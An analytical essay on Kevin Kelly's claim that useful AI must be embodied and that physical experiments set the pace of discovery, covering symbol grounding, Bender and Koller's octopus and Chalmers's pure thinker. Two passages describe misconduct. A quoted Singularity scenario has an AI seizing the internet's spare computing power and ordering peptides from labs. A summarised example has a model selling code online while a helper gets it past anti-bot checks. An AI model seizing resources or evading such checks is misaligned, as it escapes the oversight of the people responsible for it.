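# Does useful AI need a body, and does the physical world set the pace of its discoveries?

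## Kelly's argument and what "embodied" can mean

Thinkism is the belief that enough intelligence can solve problems by thinking alone. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired* magazine, coined the word in 2008 for a view he rejects. "To be useful artificial intelligences have to be embodied in the world," he wrote in *Thinkism*, an essay on his blog The Technium, "and that world will often set their pace of innovations." Whether he was right matters for any forecast of what advanced AI will do. If an AI needs a body, or at least some way to act on physical things, progress in software alone will achieve less than many people expect. If experiments on cells, materials and particles cannot go any faster, quicker thinking will speed up discovery only up to a limit.

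### The forecast and the argument against it

Kelly argued against the idea of the Singularity, a hypothetical point after which self-improving machines advance technology faster than people can follow. The best-known statement of the idea is *Technological Singularity*, by the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993). Vinge observed that people can run "what if" trials in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. He thought that machines running such trials at much higher speed would create a future as different from the human past as people are from the lower animals.

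By the time Kelly wrote, believers had given this a timetable. In the scenario he quotes from them, a smarter-than-human AI takes over the internet's unused computing power within hours. In a few more hours it solves the protein folding problem for artificial proteins (predicting what shape a given chain of amino acids will take). It then emails rush orders to a dozen laboratories that sell peptides, which are short chains of amino acids. A courier delivers the products two days later, and once mixed they assemble themselves into a tiny device that can build more advanced devices. Kelly imagines the AI arriving on 12 February 2045, the 97th birthday of the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the Singularity's most famous proponent, and says "not much" would happen the next day.

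Later arguments build on the scenario. For example, *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, attributes much of a smarter-than-human AI's power to its ability to advance science and technology.

Kelly thinks that the forecast confuses intelligence with work. His argument, set out by premise, is this:

1. The existing scientific record does not contain the knowledge that a cure for cancer, an end to ageing or a working fusion reactor would require.
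2. Only experiments and prototypes can supply the missing knowledge.
3. Many of those experiments run in calendar time (time as it passes in the world, as opposed to steps of computation), and the object under study fixes how long they last.
4. More intelligence does not shorten that time.

It follows that a machine of any intelligence would still have to wait for many of its results.

Kelly asserts the first premise more than he argues for it. He says no intelligence could work out how the human body functions by reading all the known literature and thinking about it. This is plausible for ageing but less secure as a general rule, because scientists sometimes find answers in data that others collected for another purpose, and nobody knows in advance how many such answers remain. The amount of unused knowledge in existing literature and data probably varies a good deal between fields.

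Kelly's two main examples support different parts of his argument. In the first, a cell's slow metabolism sets how long the research takes, because a researcher who wants to know how a cell ages has to let it age. The second, the particle collider, is an example of missing data. Kelly says that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would "know nothing new" without one. But the collisions are over almost at once. Designing, financing and building the machine takes years, and better engineers might well do that faster. "Nothing new" is also too strong. Theorists proposed the Higgs boson in 1964, nearly half a century before a collider detected it, so physicists needed the collider to test the hypothesis but not to form it.

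The last premise also doesn't establish the conclusion. A clever experimenter cannot speed up a cell, but this only limits how quickly one experiment can finish, not how many experiments are needed or how many can run at the same time. Kelly assumes that the project needs "tons of experiments" and that many must run one after another, since he expects immortality to take many generations of experiments on living organisms. He gives no estimate, and *Think Twice*, a 2013 reply, disputes how many experiments a better reasoner would need.

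One objection to Kelly's argument is that scientists could avoid waiting for slow cells by simulating them on a fast computer. Kelly accepts that scientists will build such models, but replies that they must still check them against real cells, at the speed of real cells. In a longer 2017 essay, Kelly added that a simulation can run faster than its subject only because it leaves something out, and that a complete simulation of a human body would run slower than the body. The second point is true but matters less than it seems to, because few questions require a complete simulation. Astronomers can compute thousands of years of planetary motion in moments by leaving out nearly everything about the planets except their masses, positions and velocities. Cells are harder to simplify because nobody yet knows which details are safe to leave out. Kelly agrees that simplified models help researchers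 pick out the most promising paths, so the disagreement here is over how much trial and error the models can replace.

Kelly also concedes that nothing in physics or in the nature of minds appears to prevent people from building a machine as smart as they are, and probably a smarter one, perhaps long before 2045. He hopes that such a machine will significantly accelerate discovery, and by 2017 he called the acceleration certain. In *A New Kind of Mind*, his answer to the website Edge's annual question, Kelly (2009) expected cheap AI that learns and improves itself to disrupt life hundreds of times more than electrification had.

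Kelly is definite that there will be no instant discoveries in the minute, hour, day or year that the machine appears. That rules out the courier with the self-assembling proteins, but much less than the essay's confident tone suggests. Suppose that some line of medical research would take people forty years and that AI cuts this to eight, a fivefold speed-up. Kelly could call that a significant acceleration and claim to have been right, but so could a believer in rapid progress. Much of the dispute is therefore about how large the speed-up will be, and the argument that physical experiments take time cannot settle this without figures for how long they take and how many a project needs.

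### Four claims inside one sentence

The word "embodied" in Kelly's forecast can mean several things. Robots with arms and legs are embodied by any definition. Andrew Philippides, a professor of bio-robotics at the University of Sussex quoted in Farsight's *Embodying Artificial Intelligence*, separates having a body from what he calls situatedness. He says a machine can be in an environment, and aware of being in it, without a body being important. Electronic Book Review's *Embodied AI* (2023) uses the term more broadly. It treats an AI that learns from online video and from scientific measurements beyond the range of human senses as grounded in a world in some ways larger than one person's, where grounding is the connection between the AI's internal states and the things they stand for. By that usage, a program on a server can be embodied without any sensors of its own. Kelly's sentence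 looks strong or weak depending on which meaning a reader has in mind, so it helps to replace the word with four separate claims.

The *constitutive claim* is that having a body or senses is part of what thinking is. For example, Kelly's 2017 essay describes the nervous system of the gut as a kind of brain that guides decisions. If a card player's gut takes part in her choice to fold, her body is doing some of the thinking, and a bodiless copy of her brain would not be thinking the same thought. This example doesn't depend on the other claims, because it doesn't matter how she learned about the physical world, and she can decide without moving anything or waiting for anything slow. The philosopher David Chalmers describes "pure thinkers", imaginary minds that reason without ever having sensed anything. If such minds are possible, the constitutive claim is false.

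According to the *developmental claim*, a mind must have had a body to learn how the physical world works, even if it can later do without one. A robot might spend years handling crockery before its makers copy its mind to a server with no camera or arm. Asked about a leaning stack of plates, the copy might correctly answer that the stack will topple. If it could have learned this only by handling things, the developmental claim holds in its case. The constitutive claim fails, because the copy thinks without a body. The copy also needs no present means of acting and doesn't have to wait for experiments. Philosophers of the embodied mind often treat the developmental and constitutive claims as one. The Philosopher's *Artificial Bodies and the Promise of Abstraction* describes a view in which abstract thought grows out of practical skill, such as making tea in an unfamiliar kitchen, and even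 the ability to imagine complex geometric figures began at some point with a bodily grasp of orientation and gesture. This view is about the origins of abstract thought, so one could accept it and still expect an accomplished geometer to go on proving theorems after losing all sensation.

The *access claim* is that a system must be able to act on the physical world, by its own or borrowed means, to produce useful results. A program that calculates the best settings for a building's cooling pumps saves no electricity until somebody connects it to the pumps. It does the same calculation whether or not it is connected, so the body is not part of its thinking. It did not learn from having a body, because engineers gave it the equations. Once it is connected, the benefit arrives within minutes, so no slow process limits progress.

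The last claim is the *pace claim*, that the speed of physical processes, not of thinking, often limits the speed of innovation. Consider a program that tests a new theory of comets by predicting when one will return. The program needs no body to think or to have learned celestial mechanics, but the test still takes decades. An arm would not shorten it, because nothing the program or its owners could do would bring the comet back sooner.

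The first half of Kelly's sentence depends on the access claim, and the second half depends on the pace claim. Neither depends on the constitutive claim, which his next lines come close to rejecting. He says that without experiments, prototypes and failures, an intelligence "can have thoughts but not results", which implies that it can think without them. Kelly doesn't make the developmental claim in the 2008 essay either. He complains there that nobody has collected the data on ageing, but a machine with hands would lack that data too.

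Taken strictly, the access claim was already false when Kelly wrote. Moravec (1995), in *Bodies, Robots, Minds*, describes two early traditions of machine intelligence. Cybernetics produced turtle-like robots that found their own way to a recharging plug, while the other tradition, called artificial intelligence, had computers proving theorems and solving calculus problems by the 1960s. A solved calculus problem is a useful result, and the computer did not have to move anything to get it. A defender could count the person who reads the printout and builds something with it as borrowed means, but then every computer with a user has access and the claim excludes nothing.

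The same difficulty affects Kelly's use of the peptide scenario. The AI in that story acts on the physical world by hiring laboratories and a courier, and the story allows two days for them. The scenario therefore already meets the access claim, so Kelly must be objecting to its assumptions that a few hours of computing can replace the missing measurements and that the first batch of proteins works. That objection depends on the pace claim and his premise about missing knowledge, not on whether the AI has a body.

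The word "often" qualifies the second half of the sentence. Neither one field in which discovery runs at the speed of computers nor one slow clinical trial can settle whether the claim about pace is true, so it has to be assessed field by field.

### How Kelly's view changed

*The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), which appeared in the online magazine Backchannel and on Kelly's blog, repeats the sentence about embodiment almost word for word. The passage on thinkism is now the last of five objections to the idea that superhuman AI will soon take over. The other four are that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" means nothing; that neither human nor artificial minds are general-purpose; that cost will limit attempts to reproduce human thought in other materials; and that no dimension of intelligence is infinite.

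Kelly also extends the charge of thinkism to AI research. He argues that nobody has evidence that thinking about intelligence is enough to create more of it, and that inventing new kinds of mind will take experiments, data, and trial and error. This is reasonable, but those experiments are mostly computations. They need chips and electricity but do not have to wait for a cell to divide, so his best argument for the pace claim does not apply to them. He also says that people think with their whole bodies, and infers that only something close to human tissue would produce very human-like thought. This is the nearest he comes to the constitutive claim, and he limits it to minds like ours. He says a mind in silicon would think differently, and he counts that difference as AI's chief asset.

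Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist and former deputy chief technology officer in the Obama White House, replied to Kelly in *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, on the blog of the university's Center for Information Technology Policy. Felten argued that superintelligence could exist even if all five of Kelly's objections were right, because it only has to outperform people and need not be human-like, general in Kelly's sense or unlimited. He answered the claim that "smarter than humans" is meaningless with a baseball analogy. Playing centre field takes many separate skills, such as running, throwing and hitting, yet every major-league centre fielder is better at the job than Felten because each of them beats him at every skill. He expected machines to overtake people gradually, in more and more dimensions.

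A reader objected below the post that we know the component skills of a centre fielder and can measure them, and asked whether anyone understands intelligence as well. That is a fair concern about measurement, but it doesn't support Kelly's stronger claim that the comparison has no meaning. Felten's reply successfully answers the title of Kelly's essay but doesn't address thinkism. He never disputes that intelligence is only one factor in progress, and everything he wrote could be true in a world with both a superintelligence and slow laboratories.

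Kelly took up the developmental claim in *The Need For a Body*, another post on The Technium. The post is undated, but the site's sequential numbering places it between images uploaded in November 2021 and *Dreams are the Default for Intelligence*, posted on 14 April 2023. He argues that an AI meant to work as a partner to people will probably need a body to understand cause and effect. A two-year-old understands gravity, continuity and near and far, he writes, "which no AI today knows". He adds that a body supplies a constant stream of sensation, and that having to act in real time forces a mind to anticipate. The body could be a humanoid robot, a vehicle, a building or thousands of sensors spread over many machines.

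Kelly's reason for wanting a body has changed since 2008, when he argued that a machine needs experiments to get results. He now argues that it needs a body to understand. He is also more tentative, calling his position a minority view and reporting that many researchers expect recorded data from cars and factory robots to be enough. He also considers that an AI might need a body only once, to work out how the world behaves, and could then pass that learning on to minds without bodies. Such a mind would be like a human mutant living on as a severed head. He resists this idea mainly by doubting that a disembodied human mind would stay sane for long, but a worry about people gives little evidence about software. He also grants that not all intelligences will need a body for what they do, which clearly departs from his 2008 sentence.

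The toddler comparison is also hard to reconcile with Kelly's own view that intelligence has many dimensions. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, a 2026 paper that also rejects ranking minds on one scale, points out that we should expect even a very capable system to fail at some seemingly obvious tasks, and that such failures do not by themselves show a lack of general intelligence. By that reasoning, a machine that knows less about gravity than a two-year-old has a gap in its abilities, and measuring the size of that gap requires tasks that involve gravity.

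Within a few years of that post, language models had become the main evidence in the argument. A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. During training, it reads some text and assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might come next. An algorithm then adjusts the numbers slightly to make the actual next word more probable, and repeats this across an enormous body of writing. To produce text, the finished network picks a likely next piece, adds it to the text and predicts again. Developers usually train the model further on images, people's ratings of its answers and tasks with checkable solutions, and connect it to tools such as a search engine. In *What is an LLM?* (2026), a computer scientist describes the whole procedure as arithmetic on a very large scale. On its own, a language model is a software-only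 system that reads and writes data and has no sensors or actuators (motors, valves, arms) in the physical world.

Kelly was impressed by language models, and in *Why Are LLMs Smart?*, posted on The Technium in 2026, he argues that their intelligence comes from the writing they learned from. He reasons that a sentence needs little more than grammar, but a paragraph needs logic, and a scientific paper is organised around hypothesis and evidence. A network that learns to continue such texts therefore picks up some of the thinking that went into them. Kelly also lists the mathematics of protein folding among the unexpected successes of language models. That credit is misplaced, because AlphaFold, the best-known program for the problem, is a specialised system that learned from protein structures, not prose. Still, protein folding was the first scientific step in the scenario he mocked in 2008,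 and he now treats it as something software has done.

Kelly's *Three Modes of Cognition*, written in February 2026, is his clearest account of what AI lacks. It divides human-like intelligence into knowledge reasoning, world sense and continuous learning. Kelly says language models already greatly exceed people in knowledge reasoning. World sense is a grasp of how objects fall, bounce and persist when out of sight, and he thinks most AIs have less of it than a five-year-old child. Continuous learning is the ability to improve on the job. He argues that current models lack it because a correction in one conversation is gone by the next, and he gives this as a major reason why AI agents have not replaced human workers. He overstates the forgetting, since some chat products store notes from earlier conversations and feed them back to the model. However, these notes do not change the network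 itself, and he has in mind learning that does.

His examples of world sense undercut the developmental claim. He cites Waymo's driverless cars and Tesla's driving software, which learned from recordings of human drivers, and Genie 3, which generates simulated environments and, by his account, learned from a vast number of YouTube videos. Genie 3 never had a body. The idea that a network can learn about the world from other people's recordings is very nearly the position he had earlier attributed to the majority and said he did not share. He adds that many jobs do not require all three modes, and that book knowledge is most of what an AI needs to answer questions. An AI of that kind is useful but embodied only in the loosest sense.

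Kelly never withdraws his claim that the physical world sets the pace of AI's discoveries, but he doesn't argue from slow experiments in either of his 2026 essays. There he says AI is held back by missing kinds of cognition, which better software might supply.

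## Whether thinking requires a body or senses

Long before computers, philosophers argued over the constitutive claim, that having a body or senses is part of what thinking is. Chalmers (2023), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, quotes Aristotle's remark that the soul never thinks without an image, and contrasts it with Descartes's view that the pure intellect thinks independently of the senses. Language models have made the question practical. If thinking requires senses and a text-only program has none, then such a program doesn't think.

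### Symbols that lead only to other symbols

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad gave the modern case for the claim in 1990, with what he called the symbol grounding problem. Someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-only dictionary would find each unknown word defined by other unknown words, and would never reach anything but more words. Scholars have deciphered ancient scripts from text, but they already spoke a language and knew what sort of things people write about. Harnad thought that a computer which only manipulates symbols is like the learner with no first language. People can interpret its symbols, as they can the words in a book, but the meaning is in their heads.

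Harnad accepted that a word can be connected to the world through other words, without its own experience. In his example, a system that has learned by sight to recognise horses and stripes could identify the first zebra it meets from the description "a horse with stripes". So even if Harnad is right, a mind needs senses only for a basic vocabulary, though his example doesn't show how large that vocabulary must be.

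In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), a paper on natural language understanding, the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue that a language model trained only to predict text has no way to learn meaning, however much text it gets. They define meaning as a set of pairs, each consisting of an expression, such as "Open the window!", and a communicative intent, in this case to get the listener to open a particular window. Understanding an expression means recovering the intent from it. On their account, the model can't learn how expressions relate to intents because it receives a great many expressions but no intents.

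They illustrate this with an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, are stuck on separate islands and chat by telegraph through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at finding statistical patterns and eventually learns to predict how B will answer A. Then it cuts the cable and pretends to be B. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for comments, the octopus doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to and can only repeat something B used to say, such as "Cool idea, great job!" A may accept that, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. Finally, a bear chases A, who has a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon, and the octopus has nothing useful to tell her.

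Bender and Koller put A's last question to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, which replied "You're not going to get away with this!" A current chatbot gives sensible advice. This doesn't refute their argument as stated, because it concerns a system trained only to predict text, and current chatbots have had other training too. The octopus also had much less to learn from than a language model does. It overheard two castaways, whereas a model's training text includes encyclopedias, survival manuals and many accounts of what happened when people tried things.

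The argument is weaker for computer code. Bender and Koller claim that a model trained on Java programs alone could not learn what the programs do when they run. They accept that real code collections include unit tests, which state what output a program should give for a particular input, and that a learner able to interpret those tests would have partial grounding. They add that a human developer would have to build in that ability. But a unit test is itself text, and experiments can test whether a large network can learn to interpret one unaided. If some text can supply part of the connection between a program and its behaviour, travel directions and laboratory reports may do the same for places and substances.

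Chalmers (2023), in the talk slides *Can Large Language Models Think?*, gives an example of how a model could learn about the world from text alone. Suppose a model is trained on a huge number of questions and answers about the New York subway, such as how many stops on which lines lead from one station to another. A single map of the network would explain all those answers, so a model that becomes good enough at predicting them may end up with something like the map. Chalmers agrees that text does not logically determine what it means, since different worlds could give rise to the same text. But perception has the same limitation. A person's experiences don't logically guarantee an external world, yet she still has good reason to believe in one because it explains them.

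Bender and Koller anticipated that translation might provide a counterexample to their conclusion. It would seem to do so if a program trained on separate bodies of text in two languages translated as accurately as one trained on matched translations. Chalmers says that language models already translate well after training on unmatched text. Bender and Koller had already replied that accurate translation may not require understanding. That reply is consistent, but it makes their thesis less informative, because a machine's lack of understanding reveals less about its abilities if it can do more without understanding.

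### Minds fitted to bodies

In *The Embodied Mind* (1991), Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch proposed an "enactive" account of the mind. On this account, an animal's perceptions and movements shape each other, and the world as the animal knows it comes out of that history of activity, rather than from building an inner picture of a ready-made world. If this is right, bodily activity is part of thinking, so a mind without a body would differ from an ordinary mind in more than its inputs.

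The philosopher Lawrence Shapiro's survey, *Embodied Cognition*, separates three ideas that often go under the same name. The first is that the body limits which concepts a creature can acquire. The second is that interaction between body and environment can replace the inner representations that psychologists used to assume, an idea that Rodney Brooks applied to robots. The third, the constitutive claim, is that the body is part of thinking and not just a cause of it. Much of the evidence that bodies influence thought does not establish this third claim, because something can influence thought without being part of it, as coffee does.

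*A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) presents the argument, made by scientists in the embodied tradition, that learning language requires a body. Without one, nobody could perform the actions that verbs such as "kick", "walk" and "swallow" describe, or feel the emotions that many words carry. The primer also notes that every human who ever learned a language had a body. But until recently only humans learned language, so their record can't show whether another kind of learner is possible.

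George Lakoff and Mark Johnson suggest that all knowledge is bodily or has bodily origins. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) discusses quantum mechanics as an example. Waves and particles extend familiar experience, but superposition (in which a system is in a combination of states at once) resembles nothing that a body encounters, and ideas of this kind are the hardest to understand. Supporters of embodiment can cite that difficulty as evidence that human thought relies on the body. But physicists routinely calculate with superposition successfully, so people can evidently use mathematics to reason about things that no bodily experience resembles.

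In a 2017 essay, François Chollet, creator of the Keras neural-network library, used similar ideas to argue against an intelligence explosion, a hypothesised process in which AI improves AI at an accelerating rate. He criticised the idea of intelligence as a "brain in jar" that engineers could improve without regard to its situation. He cited a theorem that no problem-solving method beats chance across all possible problems, and inferred that every intelligence is specialised, as a human's is for being human. He doubted that a newborn human brain would survive more than a few days in an octopus's body, because it is innately set up for a body with hands, a mouth that sucks and eyes on a moving head. He also claimed that children who grow up outside human culture never develop human intelligence.

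The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, published a point-by-point answer. MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) accepts the theorem but denies that it matters, because the real world is far more orderly than a random pick from all possible worlds. Its illustration is a coin of unknown bias. One rule always gives heads a probability of 0.73, which is ideal for a coin with exactly that bias and poor for most others. Laplace's rule of succession instead treats every bias as equally likely at the start. After M heads and N tails, it sets the probability that the next flip is heads at

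(M + 1) / (M + N + 2).

After 150 heads and 75 tails, Laplace's rule estimates the probability of heads as 151/227, or about 0.67. If the true bias is 0.73, Laplace's rule does nearly as well as the specialised rule after a couple of hundred flips, and it can also learn a bias of 0.07. Neither rule beats guessing in a world where past flips carry no information about future ones, but the theorem requires only that, and our world is not like that. An intelligence can therefore depend on some order in its surroundings and still be very general.

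Chollet's octopus example mainly tests control of limbs, and a brain that couldn't work eight arms might still be able to reason. MIRI also expects that people at a console could learn to steer an octopus-like robot by deliberate effort, much as they learn to fly aeroplanes. MIRI's reply about the isolated children is that human children reliably had company, so evolution didn't select for minds that develop without it. The children's failure therefore doesn't show that nobody could design such a mind. MIRI points to the board game Go, where AlphaGo began with records of human games, but its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned from scratch in three days and played far better than any human.

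Part of Chollet's argument still holds, because intelligence probably does need something to act on and get results from. MIRI knows of no major technical writer on the subject who believes that problem-solving can happen without an environment. AlphaGo Zero had no body, but it had an environment, since the rules of Go determined who had won each game. The need for an environment is more plausible than the constitutive claim, and a program can meet it entirely within a computer.

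### Chalmers's pure thinker

Chalmers argues against the constitutive claim. He starts from a simple argument that language models lack genuine thought because they lack the sensory capacities it requires. He calls the premise that thought requires sensory capacities the *sense-thought thesis*, and defines it as the claim that, necessarily, if something thinks at a time t, then it was able to sense at t or earlier.

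The thesis allows for earlier sensing, so a mind that lost its senses yesterday is not a counterexample. To refute the thesis, Chalmers needs a mind that never had senses. The word "necessarily" extends the thesis from people to every possible thinker. Aristotle and Aquinas believed that humans cannot think without senses, but Chalmers notes that both rejected the broader thesis because they thought angels could.

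Chalmers identifies three elements of sensing: *input* from the outside world, rich *experience*, and *analog representation*, in which the internal state resembles what it stands for, as a picture does. Seeing a tomato involves all three, but imagining one requires no input, unconscious perception involves no experience, and a digital sensor need not use an analog format. Chalmers counts anything with even one of these elements as sensing, and he includes bodily senses such as the feeling of where one's limbs are. This broad definition favors his opponents because it makes it harder to describe a thinker that never had a sense.

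Chalmers's *pure thinker* is such a being, and it has no mental imagery either. The classic similar example is the floating man of the 11th-century philosopher Avicenna (Ibn Sina). Avicenna imagined a man created fully formed in empty air, with his eyes covered and his limbs held apart. The man would perceive nothing, not even his own body, but Avicenna was sure the man would still affirm his own existence. Chalmers admits that the example isn't perfect. The man's eyes work, though covered, and he may still have sensations from inside his body. At most, the example shows that thinking doesn't depend on using one's senses.

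No real case shows that a person can think without ever having had senses. Helen Keller became deaf and blind after birth, and she could still touch, smell and taste. Chalmers thinks a human with no working senses from birth would very likely never develop the ability to think.

Chalmers therefore imagines an AI with no inputs or outputs, whose thoughts at first concern only arithmetic. It judges that one plus one is two, then proves that there are infinitely many primes. The AI would need hardware, but a circuit board isn't a body in the relevant sense, since the same program could run on a quite different machine. Nothing in this description seems contradictory. Chalmers then applies the general principle that whatever seems conceivable is possible unless there is a *defeater*, a reason to think either that it isn't really conceivable or that conceivability is misleading in this case.

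The discovery that water is H2O is an example of a defeater. Before modern chemistry, somebody could have imagined water without hydrogen, but we now know that a clear, drinkable liquid without hydrogen would not be water. Thinking might also have a hidden essence, one that involves the senses. The imagined AI would then be doing something that only resembles thinking, which Chalmers calls "schminking".

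### Five theories that could rule it out

Chalmers examines five theories that might reveal such an essence. Each has a weak version, about some thoughts, and a strong version, about all thoughts. He accepts or at least favours the weak versions, but they don't rule out the arithmetic machine, because arithmetic may not be among the thoughts that require a body. Only a strong version would, and he finds none of the strong versions convincing.

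Concept empiricism is the view that sensory experience or imagery is part of our concepts. This is plausible for the concept of red but much less plausible for the concept of two. Psychologists have long debated whether people store concepts in the formats of particular senses or in a neutral, "amodal" format. Chalmers says the current consensus is that people use both. He adds that the evidence strongly favours the amodal view for abstract subjects such as mathematics. The psychologist Arthur Glenberg disagrees and maintains that embodied systems account well for abstract thought, while Mahon (2015) argues in *Response to Glenberg* that what a concept is about does not determine the format in which people represent it. But this evidence is about human brains, and even Lawrence Barsalou, a leading defender of strong concept empiricism about humans, allows that an AI might have amodal concepts.

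*Externalism* is the view that what a thinker's thoughts are about depends partly on their surroundings. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a Twin Earth where the rivers contain a liquid that looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition. When people there say "water", they mean that liquid, even if nothing inside their heads differs from what is inside ours. Chalmers accepts this for "water" but sees no reason to extend it to "two" or "plus", which don't name a local substance.

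Chalmers helped create the theory of the *extended mind* with the philosopher Andy Clark. They argued that a tool such as a notebook can be part of a person's thinking if it plays the same role as a process inside her head. This comparison assumes that some thinking happens entirely inside the head, so it cannot show that all thinking extends beyond it.

The remaining two theories are closest to what Kelly's word "embodied" suggests. Under the strong *embodied* thesis, bodily processes are part of all thinking, and under the strong *enactive* thesis, physical action is. Chalmers discusses them in a single paragraph, where he cites recent reviews that favour the weak versions and says that arithmetic may require mental action but is much less likely to require the ability to move.

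Chalmers is right that the weak versions do not exclude the machine, but an enactive philosopher may object that he has settled the question by definition. He treats judging that something is true as the model case of thinking. Someone who starts from skilled activity, as Varela, Thompson and Rosch do, may regard judgement as a late and specialised product of that activity, and may doubt that a machine that had never done anything could judge. To answer this objection, Chalmers would need to argue for his starting point. He reports that experts find the strong theses implausible, which is some evidence against them but not an argument that a committed enactivist has to accept.

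### What a pure thinker would miss

In Chalmers's account, a pure thinker could have concepts of itself, thought, logic, cause, law and truth, though he does not claim it would have a full mental life. It could wonder whether anything else exists and hypothesize that something causes its thoughts. If it could observe its own thinking, it might even develop a small science of that thinking.

A pure thinker could not fully grasp "red", "painful" or "loud". Chalmers compares it to Mary, an imaginary scientist who knows all the physical facts about colour but has always lived in a black-and-white room. It could not know how to ride a bicycle, though it might understand some of the mechanics. Its idea of space would be mathematical. It could not think about a particular cup as "that cup" or have an ordinary concept of water or of Barack Obama, because nothing would connect it to them. Chalmers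 calls pure thinkers "structuralist", meaning that their thoughts about the outside world are mostly limited to its abstract structure.

Language restores much of this. Chalmers imagines a "pure thinker/talker", a being that receives and produces sentences but has no other senses. It could learn history and scientific laws by being told about them. It could also think about Obama, because the word "Obama" reached it through a chain of speakers that leads back to him. People acquire most of their concepts of historical figures, such as Napoleon, in the same way. The thinker/talker would still have only a partial grasp of red and would not know how to ride a bicycle.

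On Chalmers's view, the octopus might refer to coconuts when it uses the word, because the castaways who use it have handled them. It still couldn't pick a coconut out of a pile of objects. Bender and Koller treat failing to refer to objects and failing to recognize them as one failure, but a system can do the first without being able to do the second, and building a catapult depends on recognizing objects.

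Chalmers doubts that adding senses to a language model improves its performance on written tasks by much. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on standardised exams with and without image processing, and the two versions usually scored about the same. He also mentions experiments in which text-only models represented colours and directions much as models trained on images did. He expects that sufficiently powerful models would answer text questions equally well whether they received the same information as pictures or as descriptions. Text-only models can also process image files written out as text, and he is tentatively inclined to count that as a sort of sensing. Counting it that way makes it less clear what a language model without senses would be, and therefore whether the original argument applies to any actual system.

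### How much the argument proves

The step from conceivability to possibility is the easiest one to doubt. Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes, is still unproven. Its truth and its falsity both seem conceivable, yet one of them is impossible. Chalmers's principle allows for this, because a proof would be a defeater. But the example shows that something can seem conceivable merely because nobody has found the contradiction yet. Anyone who tries to imagine a pure thinker is also likely to use an inner voice or a mental image, neither of which the pure thinker has, so it is hard to be sure they have imagined the right thing.

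Harnad's original worry also applies, with more force, to a machine that has no inputs or outputs. It is unclear what would make such a machine's internal states thoughts about the number two, and not just a pattern that an observer could interpret as arithmetic. One answer is that the states stand in the right relations to one another. This may be enough for numbers, since a number arguably has no features beyond its place in a structure. Chalmers is sympathetic to a view of this kind but says that he isn't offering a theory of what gives thoughts their content, and without such a theory a sceptic can accept that the machine computes and still deny that it thinks.

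Chalmers calls his arguments far from conclusive and accepts that somebody may yet discover a deep essence that connects at least human thought to sensing. He has shown that existing theories do not establish the constitutive claim for all possible minds. This does not prove the claim false, but it undermines any argument that rules out machine thought simply because a machine has no senses.

Ma and Narayanan (2026) do not cite Chalmers in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, but their conclusion appears to conflict with his. They define intelligence as having motivation, the ability to predict, an understanding of causes, and learning from experience. They think prediction needs no grounding, because language models predict text so well from statistics alone. They think the other three do need it, because a system cannot prefer one outcome to another, or find out what its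 actions cause, unless its symbols have a consistent connection to something outside them. That something can be digital. Their example is a language model on a server that earns money by selling code fixes online, while a cooperative person transfers the funds and gets the model past checks meant to block bots.

Chalmers credits his pure thinker with a concept of cause even though it has no environment of any kind. Much of the conflict with Ma and Narayanan arises because he is asking what it takes to have a thought, while they are asking what it takes to pursue goals well. A pure thinker could have thoughts yet pursue goals poorly. The word "grounding" also causes confusion. Chalmers notes in *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023) that AI researchers use it roughly for processing caused by sensory inputs and the environment, whereas philosophers use it for the way more fundamental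 things make up less fundamental ones.

Ma and Narayanan acknowledge that their conclusion depends on their definitions. They expect AI will probably arise first in embodied form, because a rich and consistent digital environment is hard to build. They also accept that intuition about physical things may require a body, but they argue that intelligence doesn't require such intuition. That is reasonable for an agent that sells code, but a lack of physical intuition would seriously limit one that had to design a catapult.

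Turner extends the case against embodiment to consciousness, arguing that if consciousness doesn't need sensory processing, then a conscious AI, if one is possible, wouldn't need a body. One supporting argument relies on the possibility of what some Buddhists and mystics call pure consciousness. But any meditator who reports such a state has working senses and a lifetime of using them, so these reports have the same weakness as the floating man thought experiment.

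### Discovery without thought

Chalmers's example is an odd one for judging Kelly's forecast, because a pure thinker that proved a great theorem could not communicate the proof and so would be no use to anybody. A useful system needs outputs, but it is much less clear that it needs to think.

Suppose the constitutive claim is true and everything a language model does is schminking. A mathematician could still check a model's proof that there are infinitely many primes line by line, because the proof's validity doesn't depend on what produced it. Chalmers (2023), in *do language models require sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?*, the slides for a debate at New York University, remarks that this substitute for thought "seems good enough". He distinguishes behaving as if one understands from experiencing understanding, and thinks current models may do the first without the second.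 He also thinks that whether they "really" understand becomes, at some point, a question about words. Even Bender and Koller, who deny that language models learn meaning, accept that what they do learn is very useful in applications.

The philosophers Daniel Stoljar and Zhihe Vincent Zhang use an argument about rationality to conclude that language models do not think. *How LLMs Might Think* (Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager, 2026) replies that the argument fails and that models, if they think at all, probably do so only by association, without reasoning. Whichever view is right, a chemist can still test the compounds a model suggests.

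Checking an AI's work matters more if its thinking is strange or absent. People usually assume that someone who can prove theorems also knows that a dropped cup falls. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that a machine's excellent performance on one type of task does not justify assuming it has broad abilities beyond that task. A program with no practical grasp of balance might produce correct equations for a bicycle but design a frame that nobody can ride. A test ride would expose the fault, whether or not the program had been thinking when it designed the frame.

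## Whether a system can understand the physical world from text, images and video

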